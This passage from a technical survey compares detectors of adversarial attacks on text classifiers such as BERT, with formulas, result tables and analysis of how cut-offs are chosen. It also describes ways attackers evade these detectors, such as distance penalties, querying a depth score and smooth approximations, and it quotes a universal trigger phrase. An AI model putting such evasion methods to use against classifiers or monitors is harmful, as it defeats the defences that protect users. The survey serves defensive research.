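3. In each class, it looks for the most compact group containing slightly more than half of the sentences, and computes the mean and covariance from that group alone. This technique is called the Minimum Covariance Determinant.
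4. It computes the likelihood of a new sentence under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for the predicted class.

With $D^2$ now computed from the reduced embedding, the score is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2} D^2(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det(2\pi\Sigma_c)$$

A low value suggests an attack. The second term is the same for all sentences that share a predicted label, so the score ranks those sentences by distance alone.

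The table shows TPR10 with BERT as the victim model, as RDE adds each step.

| Dataset and attack | Plain Gaussian | With kernel PCA | Full RDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 86.3% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 77.8% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 33.3% | 61.3% | 66.1% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 23.2% | 46.6% | 54.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from kernel PCA. RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and victim model that Yoo and colleagues tested, but it did much worse on the short sentences of SST-2. Detectors that mask words have the same weakness. Masking seems to remove too much of a short sentence, but there must be another cause as well, because RDE removes no words.

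RDE also loses accuracy when attacks continue past the decision boundary, because the embedding then moves towards the clean sentences of the wrong class. To reduce this loss, Yoo and colleagues briefly trained the victim model to make less confident predictions on 80 attacked sentences that the defender had already caught. This raised AUC from 92.9% to 94.5% against a continued TextFooler attack on RoBERTa, still below the 98.6% for the ordinary attack.

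An attacker who knows about the detector can also target the score. In tests on images, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) added a small penalty for Mahalanobis distance to an attack, and detection fell from 100% to 0%. The attack worked equally well against a detector fitted to different data, so the attacker needed to know only the type of detector. Evasion is harder in text, where an attacker has to use real words. When Yoo and colleagues kept altering sentences until the model was almost certain of the wrong label, the altered sentences evaded RDE but had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning.

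### LAROUSSE measures depth instead of distance

Colombo and colleagues wanted a score that gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Their detector, LAROUSSE, measures how deep an embedding lies within the training embeddings of the predicted class. It uses the halfspace-mass depth:

$$D_{HM}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{H}\big[P(H)\big]$$

A halfspace $H$ is everything on one side of a flat cut through the space, and $P(H)$ is the share of the class's training sentences on that side. The formula averages this share over random halfspaces that contain $h(x)$. A sentence in the middle of the class tends to be on the more crowded side of a cut, while an outlier tends to be on the emptier side.

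To estimate the average, LAROUSSE makes 10,000 random cuts. For each one, it draws 32 training sentences from the class, projects them onto a random direction, and places the cut at a random point in the middle half of their range. It stores the share of sentences on each side, so scoring a new sentence only requires checking which side of each cut it is on. In an invented example with four cuts, a clean sentence is on sides that hold 75, 60, 55 and 70% of the training sentences, so its depth is the average, 0.65. An attacked sentence is on the opposite side of every cut except the third, so its depth is (0.25 + 0.40 + 0.55 + 0.30)/4 = 0.375. LAROUSSE flags a sentence when its depth is at or below the cut-off.

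The depth changes only when the embedding crosses a cut, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker who uses gradients can't tell which way to move. This protection is limited, because attacks such as TextFooler and PWWS don't use gradients. They could query the detector and keep the changes that raise the depth. An attacker could also replace the depth with a smooth approximation and follow its gradient.

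LAROUSSE doesn't invert a covariance matrix or assume a Gaussian distribution. Averaged over three datasets and nine attacks on BERT, its AUC was 92.0%, compared with 88.8% for Mahalanobis distance on the same embeddings. With each cut-off set to catch 90% of attacks, LAROUSSE flagged 32.1% of clean sentences and the Mahalanobis detector flagged 49.7%. But the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 32.3% when it used the logits instead of the embedding. The formula given for the Mahalanobis baseline contains no kernel PCA, so the comparison may not have included the full version of RDE.

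### SCAD and its reversed rule

*SCAD* (2024) groups the clean embeddings by similarity rather than by label. Each group occupies its own subspace, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the full embedding. The detector assigns a new sentence to the nearest subspace, projects it onto that subspace, and computes its likelihood $L(x)$ under a Gaussian fitted to that group.

The printed rule classifies a sentence as attacked if $L(x) > \gamma$. This contradicts the rest of the paper, in which attacked sentences get low probabilities and $\gamma$ is far below the likelihood at the centre of a group. This rule would flag the most typical clean sentences, so it should be $L(x) < \gamma$.

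Another problem is that the projection discards the part of the embedding that lies outside the subspace, so a sentence could be far from every subspace and still get a high likelihood. This does not seem to have hurt the results much. On Yelp reviews, SCAD caught 98.1% of TextFooler attacks, compared with 78.7% for ADDMU, the uncertainty-based detector. SCAD still caught 97.6% when the attack continued past the boundary. On SST-2, it led ADDMU by only one point on ordinary TextFooler attacks.

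### Local intrinsic dimensionality and distances in several models

The detectors so far summarise a whole class or group. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, look only at the training sentences nearest to the input. Their first detector adapts a measure from image research, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

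$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly neighbours accumulate as the search widens. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is about 1.7. With neighbours at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0, it is about 26, because none are close by and all four are at almost the same distance. LID depends only on the ratios between the distances, so doubling all four leaves it unchanged, although Liu and colleagues say that compact neighbours give a low LID.

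The detector computes one LID value for each of BERT's 12 layers. A logistic regression then adds up these values with learned weights and converts the total to a probability, which is the final score. Liu and colleagues trained the regression on both clean and attacked text.

Their second detector, the MultiDistance Representation Ensemble (MDRE), uses plain distance. In each of four language models, it finds the nearest training sentence with the same predicted label as the input:

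$$d_j(x) = \min_{i:\, z(x_i) = z(x)} \lVert h_j(x) - h_j(x_i) \rVert_2$$

Here $h_j$ is the embedding from model $j$ (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet or BART). Another logistic regression combines the four distances. An attacked sentence should have a larger distance, because its wrong label means it is compared with sentences from the wrong class.

The table shows detection accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, where guessing would give 50%. All the attacks target BERT. The phrase attack translates a text into other languages and back. The MultiNLI task is to classify how two sentences are related. The last column shows how often RoBERTa labels the attacked texts correctly.

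| Dataset and attack | LID | MDRE | RoBERTa correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, letters | 91.4% | 91.9% | 86.1% |
| IMDB, words | 84.1% | 75.6% | 87.1% |
| IMDB, phrases | 90.9% | 95.1% | 32.2% |
| MultiNLI, letters | 73.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% |
| MultiNLI, words | 58.5% | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| MultiNLI, phrases | 61.5% | 68.1% | 39.0% |

The last column suggests a simpler detector for IMDB, which has only two labels. This detector would flag every review on which RoBERTa and BERT disagree. They disagree whenever RoBERTa labels an attacked review correctly, because the attack has fooled BERT. RoBERTa is 95.3% accurate on clean reviews, so it should disagree with BERT on at most about 5% of those that BERT labels correctly. Flagging disagreements would therefore be about 91% accurate against the word attack, better than either of the other detectors, unless the clean reviews in the test were unusually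 hard. Against the phrase attack, where the distances help most, it would be only about 64% accurate because most of those attacks fool RoBERTa too.

### Neighbours that do not match the model's reasons

Tonni and Dras (2023), in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*, compare nearest neighbours and influence functions as ways of choosing relevant training sentences. An influence function estimates how the model's loss on an input would change if a given training sentence had counted slightly more during training. A sentence is helpful if the extra weight would lower the loss and harmful if it would raise it.

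For a clean input, the training sentences that most influence the model's prediction should also be among the input's nearest neighbours. An attack moves the input's embedding to a new neighbourhood, so the influential sentences and the nearest neighbours should overlap less. The nearest-neighbour influence method (NNIF) takes the 500 most helpful and 500 most harmful sentences from a random sample of 6,000. It records each sentence's distance from the input and its rank among the input's neighbours, then passes the resulting 2,000 numbers to a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked text.

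NNIF detected word attacks with 89.9% accuracy on IMDB and 73.5% on MultiNLI, the best result on both datasets. Against letter attacks on IMDB, it was 100% accurate. Those attacks are relatively easy to detect because they can make up to 256 changes to a review, but the other detectors reached at most 91.7%. NNIF's drawback is the amount of computation needed to calculate influence, which led Tonni and Dras to limit every detector to 10,000 texts.

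Tonni and Dras also tested Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, using a logistic regression. Combining the distances from several layers gave 81.5% accuracy against word attacks on IMDB, but the last layer alone gave 53.6%, hardly better than guessing. The last-layer result is surprising because Yoo and colleagues obtained an AUC above 92% on IMDB from a single layer of BERT, even without kernel PCA. The two tests used different attacks, Tonni and Dras had added extra layers to BERT, and they measured the distance to the nearest class instead of the predicted one. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

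### Sharpness looks for the worst small push

The next two detectors push the vectors that enter the model, one for each token. These vectors can change by any amount, so the detector doesn't need to find a suitable replacement word. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, search for the small push that does the most damage. If $v$ contains the input vectors and $\ell$ is the loss for the predicted label, the score is

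$$s(x) = \max_{\lVert v' - v \rVert \leq \epsilon} \ell(v', z(x)) - \ell(v, z(x))$$

Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence. If the worst push lowers a clean sentence's confidence from 0.99 to 0.97, the loss rises by 0.02. If it lowers an attacked sentence's confidence from 0.56 to 0.10, the loss rises by 1.72. Zheng and colleagues attribute this difference to attacked sentences lying near the decision boundary, and to training, which lowers the loss around clean sentences. By this account, continuing an attack past the boundary should make it harder to detect.

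The detector finds the push by taking repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss, and returning to the allowed region if a step leaves it. Some searches get closer to the maximum than others, which makes the scores hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore track the Frank–Wolfe gap $g$, an estimate of how much further the loss could rise within the region. They shrink the steps as the gap approaches a target $g_{\min}$:

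$$\eta_k = \max\left\{0, \; \frac{g_{\min} - g_k}{g_{\min} - g_0} \, \eta_0\right\}$$

With a starting gap of 1.0, a target of 0.2 and a current gap of 0.6, the step is half its original size. The paper prints "min" in place of "max", which would make every step zero until the search reached its target. Without the step-size adjustment, AUC against BERT-Attack on SST-2 fell from 95.4% to 81.1%.

Sharpness did better than RDE in most of the tests. Against TextFooler on BERT, its AUC was 92.8% on SST-2 (80.1% for RDE), 96.0% on IMDB (92.8%) and 98.8% on AG News (94.5%). Against TF-adj, the stricter version of TextFooler, the AUC on AG News was only 72.8% for sharpness and 67.0% for RDE, whereas Yoo and colleagues had reported 97.5% for RDE in that setting. TF-adj succeeds on only about 5% of AG News items, so Zheng and colleagues may have needed to include failed attacks to fill their test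 set of 2,000.

### UAPAD uses the same push for every sentence

Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, avoid a new search for each sentence. Their detector, UAPAD, computes one universal perturbation $\delta$ in advance, a push that changes the victim model's label for most inputs. It then compares two labels:

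$$z(x) \neq z(x + w\delta)$$

Here $x$ stands for the sentence's input vectors, and $w$, set to 0.5, controls the strength of the push. UAPAD flags the sentence if the labels differ. The weakened push is meant to be strong enough to move an attacked sentence back across the boundary but too weak to carry a clean one across.

UAPAD can compute $\delta$ without the victim model's training data. It starts with sentences from an unrelated dataset and adjusts their vectors until the model's confidence in its prediction for each one is above 85%. It then adjusts $\delta$, keeping its length fixed, to raise the loss on all the sentences together until the model predicts the same label for most of them.

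UAPAD must catch some attacks that already have the label it pushes towards, although such a push might be expected to miss them. Its F1 score against TextFooler on SST-2 was 83.1%, which is possible only if it caught at least 71% of the attacks. It did best on AG News, with an accuracy of 94.4 to 95.8% against three attacks, compared with 85.0 to 88.2% for RDE. Checking 1,500 SST-2 sentences took 3.58 seconds, hardly longer than the 3.42 seconds for ordinary classification, because the two predictions can run in parallel.

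UAPAD gives a yes-or-no answer rather than a score, so it has no AUC, and a defender can adjust its false-positive rate only by changing $w$. The drop in confidence after the push could serve as an ordinary detection score.

### What a defender gains and loses by not rewording

The table lists what each detector needs to compute its result, apart from any sentences used to choose its settings and cut-off. It also includes MLMD, the mask-and-refill detector of Zhang and colleagues, for comparison.

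| Detector | Access to the victim model | Clean text | Attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDE, LAROUSSE | Embeddings | Labelled training text | No |
| SCAD | Embeddings | Training text | No |
| LID | Embeddings from every layer | Training text | Yes |
| MDRE | Labels and embeddings, plus three other models | Training text | Yes |
| NNIF | Embeddings and gradients | Labelled training text | Yes |
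| Sharpness | Gradients for every input | No | No |
| UAPAD | Input vectors, and gradients once | Unrelated text | No |
| MLMD | Labels only | No | No |

Rewording is the only detector in the table that can work through a commercial service that returns only labels. A company may also be unable to share its training text for privacy reasons, which rules out the detectors in the first five rows.

In return, these detectors don't depend on finding the right word to replace. This helps especially against the phrase attack, which can rewrite a whole sentence and leave no single word to undo. They also avoid the damage masking does to a clean sentence. RDE and LAROUSSE need only one pass through the victim model, whereas MLMD needs 61 for a 20-word sentence. But not all of these detectors save time. Sharpness needs a series of gradient steps, and NNIF is slower still.

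A reviewer also can't tell from a distance or depth which word to inspect, whereas a reworded copy that changes the label shows where to start. And an embedding can be far from the training sentences just because the topic is new. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy on MultiNLI to this, since its test sentences come from different sources than the training sentences. Rewording compares the input with versions of itself, so an unfamiliar topic matters less as long as the label is stable.

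## How the cut-off is chosen and when one number is enough

A detection score ranks sentences from least to most suspicious, and the cut-off is the score at which the detector starts to flag them. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more clean sentences. A defender can choose the cut-off using only clean text, by checking how high ordinary sentences score. This is useful because nobody has examples of future attacks.

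### When a single cut-off is the best rule

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, identifies the detector that catches the most attacks for a given false-positive rate. Suppose a defender can accept false alarms on 10% of clean sentences. The detector should use them on the scores that bring in the most attacks for each false alarm. To find these, it compares how common each score $s$ is among adversarial examples and among clean ones:

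$$\Lambda(s) = \frac{p_{\text{adv}}(s)}{p_{\text{clean}}(s)}$$

This quantity is the likelihood ratio. If 6% of adversarial examples and 2% of clean ones score about 0.4, the ratio there is 3. The best rule flags every score whose ratio is above a constant set as low as the 10% limit allows.

This rule is the same as a cut-off on $s$ if the ratio always rises with the score, because all the scores with a high enough ratio then lie above a single point. This holds, for example, for two bell-shaped distributions of equal width if the adversarial one is centred on a higher score.

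Applied in this way, the lemma covers only rules that use the score alone. A detector that also uses sentence length may do better, and no cut-off will work well if the score hardly separates the two groups.

### A score that needs two cut-offs

The condition can fail for RDE, the detector that flags sentences whose embeddings lie far from the centre of their predicted class. RDE reduces each embedding to 100 numbers. If these follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance of clean sentences from the centre averages 100 and is below 70 for only 1% of them. A sentence almost exactly at the centre would therefore be very unusual, but RDE would treat it as the least likely to be adversarial.

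An attack that continues past the decision boundary moves the embedding towards the centre of the wrong class, and could in principle bring it closer to that centre than clean sentences normally are. The table assumes that 40% of attacks do this. The figures for clean sentences follow from the Gaussian distribution, and the figures for attacks are invented.

| Squared distance | Clean | Adversarial | Likelihood ratio |
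|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 1% | 40% | 40 |
| 70 to 118.5 | 89% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Above 118.5 | 10% | 50% | 5 |

A single cut-off at 118.5 catches half of the attacks and flags 10% of clean sentences. Flagging scores at both the low and high ends catches 90% of the attacks and flags 11% of clean sentences. The defender could do this with two cut-offs, or could define a new score as the absolute difference between the squared distance and 100, which would need only one cut-off.

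There is no evidence that real attacks on text overshoot like this. Yoo and colleagues also found more outliers among clean embeddings than a Gaussian distribution would have, so the true percentages would differ.

### Tuning on labelled attacks

A defender who has examples of attacked sentences can try many cut-offs and keep the best. Zhang and colleagues kept the cut-off with the highest accuracy for MLMD, the mask-and-refill detector, and the one with the highest F1 score for GradMLMD, the faster version that masks only some of the words.

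These two criteria can lead to different cut-offs. The table applies both to the ten invented sentences from the opening section, five clean and five adversarial.

| Cut-off | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 40% | 80% | 83% |
| 0.30 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 0% | 80% | 75% |

Accuracy is the same in all three rows because each step down the table removes one false alarm and adds one missed attack. F1 is highest at the lowest cut-off because it does not count clean sentences that the detector correctly accepts. A defender with a 10% limit on false alarms would have to choose 0.50.

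*Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports a full sweep of cut-offs for LBD-UAA, which scores a text by the gap between its highest and lowest token losses. The detector is designed to catch universal triggers, short phrases that an attacker computes once and can add to any text of a given class. For example, putting "ransacked sorriest garbage" in front of positive film reviews makes the victim model, a type of LSTM, label them negative.

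The paper tests cut-offs from 0.2 to 1.6 on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. The table shows precision (the share of flagged texts that are attacks), the true-positive rate (TPR) and F1, all in percent.

| Cut-off | AG News: precision | TPR | F1 | SST-2: precision | TPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84.4 | 100 | 91.4 | 70.4 | 100 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 90.9 | 100 | 95.2 | 74.5 | 100 | 85.3 |
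| 0.8 | 93.6 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 99.6 | 87.4 |
| 1.0 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 79.7 | 99.1 | 87.7 |
| 1.2 | 95.8 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 80.2 | 97.4 | 87.9 |
| 1.4 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 96.1 | 81.3 | 95.0 | 87.4 |
| 1.6 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 82.3 | 90.5 | 86.2 |

Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off of 1.2, which has the highest reported F1 score on both datasets. But the AG News score of 97.7% can't be right, because F1 should lie between the precision and the true-positive rate. The F1 scores they report for the four news topics average 96.5%, slightly below the score at 1.0.

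The error makes little practical difference because F1 hardly changes between 0.8 and 1.2. However, the balance between false positives and missed attacks does change. On AG News, raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 1.2 reduces the false-positive rate from about 6.8% to 4.2% but increases the share of missed attacks from 0.3% to 2.8%. A defender who looked only at F1 would treat these two settings as equivalent.

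### Setting the cut-off from clean scores

A defender can set the cut-off using only clean sentences, by deciding what share of them can be wrongly flagged and choosing the score that flags that share. Yoo and colleagues use a false-positive rate of 10% in all their RDE tests. They say the right rate depends on how critical safety is in the application, and they expect the standard to become stricter as detectors improve.

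Suppose a defender scores 20 clean sentences and sorts the results:

0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.21, 0.34, 0.62

At a rate of 10%, the detector is allowed to flag two of the 20 clean sentences, so the cut-off can be anywhere above 0.21 and up to 0.34. Any cut-off in this range flags the same two sentences, but the choice affects how many new clean sentences are flagged. The 20 scores divide the scale into 21 gaps, counting the two open ends, and before the defender sees any scores, a new clean sentence is equally likely to land in each gap. Three gaps lie above 0.21 and two lie above 0.34. On average, a cut-off just above 0.21 therefore flags 3/21, or 14.3%, of new clean sentences, while a cut-off of 0.34 flags 2/21, or 9.5%.

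Even the second choice can go wrong if the 20 sentences happen to have unusually low scores. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, use a stricter method for a detector of adversarial images. They sort $n$ clean scores, use the $k$-th lowest as the cut-off, and flag only inputs that score above it. The rank $k$ is the smallest one for which

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-\alpha)^i \alpha^{n-i} \leq \delta$$

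Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-positive rate and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Exactly a share $1-\alpha$ of all clean inputs would score below the ideal cut-off. The sum is the probability that at least $k$ of the $n$ scores fall below the ideal cut-off, in which case the $k$-th score is too low to use as the cut-off.

The next table shows the result for a 10% false-positive rate and a 5% risk of exceeding it.

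| Clean sentences | Rank of the cut-off | Clean sentences above it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None is safe enough | – |
| 29 | 29th (the highest) | 0 |
| 100 | 96th | 4 |
| 1,000 | 916th | 84 |

With 20 sentences, there is a 12% chance that even the highest score is too low to use as the cut-off. The safety margin shrinks as the number of sentences grows. With 1,000 sentences, the cut-off flags 8.4% of them, not far below the 10% limit.

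This guarantee only covers clean inputs from the same source as those used to set the cut-off. A cut-off chosen on news items may produce many more false alarms on film reviews. And because the method uses no attacks to set the cut-off, it can't show how many attacks the detector will catch.

Scores that count labels cause a smaller problem. For a seven-word sentence, MLMD makes 21 local samples, so its score can take only 22 values. Many clean sentences will share the same score, so the closest available cut-off may flag slightly more or less than 10% of them.

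### A preset cut-off

Zhu and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.09 for RTD-Guard on every dataset. They say they chose it on a validation set but don't describe the set, so it may have contained attacked text even though the detector itself needs none.

The preset cut-off seems to have suited all three datasets that Zhu and colleagues tested. Against TextFooler on Yelp reviews, for example, RTD-Guard's F1 score was 95.8%. With equal numbers of clean and attacked reviews, a detector can score this high only if it flags fewer than 9% of the clean ones. This assumes that they calculated F1 at the preset cut-off, which they don't state explicitly.

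All these tests used BERT as the victim model, and the same cut-off may not suit other models. GradMask computes the same squared change in confidence but uses gradients to choose which words to mask. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on AG News items attacked with TextFooler, its accuracy was 96.2% with BERT as the victim model and 80.0% with a CNN. They explain that CNNs and LSTMs tend to give more moderate confidences than BERT, so the changes after masking are also more moderate, and it is hard to find a cut-off that separates clean text from attacked text.

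### Tuning and testing on the same sentences

If researchers choose the cut-off that works best on a set of sentences and then report results on those same sentences, the results will look somewhat too good. The table shows how researchers chose each cut-off and whether they describe testing it on separate sentences.

| Detector | Choice of cut-off | Uses attacked text | Separate test data |
|---|---|---|---|
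| MLMD | Highest accuracy | Yes | None described |
| GradMLMD | Highest F1 | Yes | None described |
| LBD-UAA | Highest F1 | Yes | No |
| RDE | 10% false-positive rate | No | None described for the cut-off |
| RTD-Guard | Preset at 0.09 | Unclear | Validation set not described |
| VoteAlign | Rank among clean scores | No | Yes |

For both MLMD and GradMLMD, Zhang and colleagues collected 500 clean and 500 attacked texts for each setting, and they mention no further split. For LBD-UAA, the precision and true-positive rate at 1.2 in the sweep are exactly the averages of the main results for each class, so Chen and colleagues must have used the same texts for the sweep and the main results.

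Yoo and colleagues set aside 30% of the test data for IMDB and AG News, but only to tune FGWS, the word-frequency detector they compared with RDE. They seem to have chosen RDE's cut-off using the test sentences themselves, so that it flagged exactly 10% of the clean ones. Their results therefore show how many attacks RDE catches at that false-alarm rate, but not how close to 10% the rate would be if a defender applied a preset cut-off to new text. Wan and Yang, by contrast, used 50,000 clean images to set the cut-off and another 100,000 to count false alarms.

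The effect on the published figures is probably small, because it is hard to overfit a single number to 1,000 texts. In Chen and colleagues' sweep, choosing 0.8 instead of 1.2 on SST-2 would have lowered F1 by less than half a point. A more serious limitation is that a cut-off tuned on attacked text is fitted to particular attacks. These tests don't show whether a cut-off tuned on TextFooler's output would also suit an attack whose examples have lower scores.

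### Different cut-offs for short texts and for each class

LBD-UAA's false-positive rate depends heavily on text length. When Chen and colleagues compared it with other detectors, it flagged 6.8% of clean AG News items, 16.8% of clean sentences in the film-review dataset MR and 28.6% in SST-2. They seem to have used a cut-off of about 0.8 for this comparison, not the chosen 1.2, since the true-positive rates (99.6% on AG News and 99.5% on SST-2) match that row of the sweep almost exactly.

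Chen and colleagues argue that in a short text, one token can easily carry much of the weight in the prediction, which creates a large gap between the highest and lowest token values even when nobody has attacked the text. They therefore added a second condition for short texts. Trigger words tend to have much lower values than ordinary words, so the detector can accept a short text with a large gap if its lowest value is not below the average of the lowest values across the texts in the dataset. This condition cut false alarms by about half on both SST-2 and MR, with no significant drop in the true-positive rate.

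The false-positive rate also varies with the class of the text. At the chosen cut-off of 1.2, precision on SST-2 was 86.6% for one sentiment and 73.9% for the other. With equal numbers of clean and attacked sentences, these figures imply false-positive rates of about 15% and 34%. In a separate test with PWWS attacks on AG News, LBD-UAA flagged 3.7% of clean world news and 8.2% of clean science news.

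A defender can respond by choosing a separate cut-off $\gamma_g$ for each group $g$ of sentences, such as short texts with a predicted label of "positive":

$$d(x) = 1 \quad \text{if } s(x) \geq \gamma_{g(x)}$$

The detector can use a separate cut-off for each group of sentences, because the length and predicted label that define the groups are available for every incoming sentence. Suppose half of all clean sentences are short, and a common cut-off flags 18% of the short ones and 2% of the long ones. The overall rate is the intended 10%, but short sentences are falsely flagged nine times as often as long ones. Setting each group's cut-off from its own clean scores would bring both rates to 10%.

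Setting the same false-alarm rate in every group doesn't necessarily catch the most attacks. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector that catches the most for a given overall false-alarm rate uses the same minimum likelihood ratio in every group, so it allows more false alarms in groups where doing so catches more attacks. Finding those cut-offs requires attacked text, which isn't needed to equalize false-alarm rates.

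More groups also require more clean text. Four topics and three length bands make 12 groups, which would need 1,200 clean sentences at 100 per group. An attacker might also lengthen a message to move it into a group with a more lenient cut-off.

If a clean image has a higher score than an attacked one, no cut-off can accept the first and flag the second. Wan and Yang therefore check each image that exceeds the cut-off with a second classifier, which uses the victim model's internal features. Their detector raises an alarm only if both tests flag the image. The second test can only remove alarms, so the limit on the false-positive rate still holds, but some of the alarms it removes may be correct. In their main test, the detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks with 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean images, while the best competing detector caught 95.56% with 89 false alarms. The extra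 condition in LBD-UAA appears to work on the same principle.

### Replacing the cut-off with a trained classifier

MLMD's score reduces a sentence's local samples to one number, the share that keep the sentence's label. To test whether this loses useful information, Zhang and colleagues trained two classifiers on the full set of results. One is a small three-layer neural network, and the other is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For each local sample, the classifiers receive a margin, which is the confidence in the input's original label minus the highest confidence in any other label. WDR uses the same margin but computes it from logits. The table shows detection accuracy in percent, averaged over PWWS, TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. "Sorted" margins are in ascending order, and "unsorted" margins follow the order of the words.

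| Dataset and victim model | Cut-off | XGBoost, sorted | Network, sorted | Network, unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 95.8 | 95.9 | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| AG News, CNN | 96.2 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 94.8 |
| IMDB, BERT | 94.5 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 87.7 |
| IMDB, CNN | 91.1 | 94.5 | 91.5 | 89.8 |
| SST-2, BERT | 85.5 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| SST-2, CNN | 83.0 | 85.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 |

In most rows, the cut-off does about as well as the better classifier. With 1,000 test texts, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so chance could explain the differences on AG News and for BERT on IMDB. XGBoost's gain for the CNN on IMDB is more convincing, because it beat the cut-off on all four attacks, by 2.5 to 4.0 points. For the CNN on SST-2, it beat the cut-off by 1.7 to 4.8 points.

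Sorting matters because a word's position doesn't show how much the word affects the label. The tenth word may be decisive in one review and irrelevant in the next, so the network can learn little from the tenth margin. After sorting, the first margin always belongs to the sample that weakened the label most. An average IMDB review also produces about 645 margins, and each setting has only 1,000 texts, so a network can easily learn accidental patterns. With BERT as the victim model, the unsorted network was 3.9 to 8.9 points less accurate on IMDB than the plain cut-off.

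Zhang and colleagues conclude that confidences add little to the labels in this setting, perhaps because masking and refilling already separate the two groups well. However, the comparison changes both the method and the input, since the trained classifiers use confidences while the cut-off uses only labels. A cut-off on the average margin would have shown how much of XGBoost's gain comes from training.

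XGBoost also needs a cut-off, because it returns a probability that the text is adversarial and the defender must decide how high that probability has to be to flag the text. Training therefore produces a new score, ideally one that follows the likelihood ratio more closely. Training requires attacked text, whereas a defender can set a cut-off for MLMD's original score from clean text alone.

### When attacks are rare

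Most tests use about as many attacked sentences as clean ones, but in an actual service attacks may be rare. At a 10% false-positive rate, RTD-Guard catches 97.5% of TextFooler attacks on AG News. Suppose it checks 10,000 items, of which 100, or 1%, are attacks. On average, it flags 97.5 of the attacks and 990 of the 9,900 clean items. The share of flagged items that are attacks is then

$$\frac{97.5}{97.5 + 990} \approx 9\%$$

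About ten of every 11 alarms are false. More generally, if $\pi$ is the share of all inputs that are attacks,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate. With the same detector and cut-off, precision depends on $\pi$ as follows:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Share of flagged inputs that are attacks |
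|---|---|
| 50% | 90.7% |
| 10% | 52.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% |

The detector is still useful when only 1% of items are attacks. A reviewer who reads only the flagged items has about 1,090 to read instead of 10,000, and only about 0.03% of the accepted items are attacks. But automatically deleting every flagged item would remove a tenth of the legitimate ones.

Yoo and colleagues saw this effect in their tests. TF-adj, the stricter version of TextFooler, seldom succeeds, so when they kept all the clean sentences and only the successful attacks, the clean sentences greatly outnumbered the attacks. On IMDB, with about nine clean reviews for each attacked one, RDE's F1 score fell from 95.0% to 73.7%, although it still caught 98.8% of the attacks. On AG News, F1 fell from 95.4% to 47.4%, while the share of attacks caught fell only from 98.2% to 96.6%. These figures imply that fewer than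 a third of the flagged news items were attacks. AUC hardly changed on either dataset because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

The best cut-off therefore depends on how common attacks are and on the cost of each kind of error. If a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$ and a missed attack costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, the total expected cost is lowest when the detector flags scores for which

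$$\Lambda(s) \geq \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed attack is as bad as a false alarm, and clean and attacked sentences are equally common, the right-hand side is 1. Choosing the cut-off with the highest accuracy, as MLMD does, targets this point. If only 1% of inputs are attacks, the first fraction becomes 99, and the same cut-off is right only if a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

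Chen and colleagues argue that catching attacks matters far more in practice than avoiding false alarms. This may be true for a filter that stops fraudulent messages, if a person checks what it flags. The argument is less convincing for a company that averages thousands of customer reviews, because one missed attack barely changes the average. If 1% of the reviews were attacks and LBD-UAA had the same error rates as on SST-2, the company would discard more than a quarter of its genuine reviews, and only about 3% of the discarded reviews would be attacks.

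## Measured detection rates, costs and gaps in the tests

Most published detection rates come from tests in which researchers run existing attacks on a trained classifier, mix the results with clean sentences and count how many of each a detector flags. The best detectors now catch more than 95% of attacks at a 10% false-positive rate on long reviews and news items. Detection rates are much lower on short sentences and can also vary considerably with the choice of attacks and clean text.

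### How researchers build the test sets

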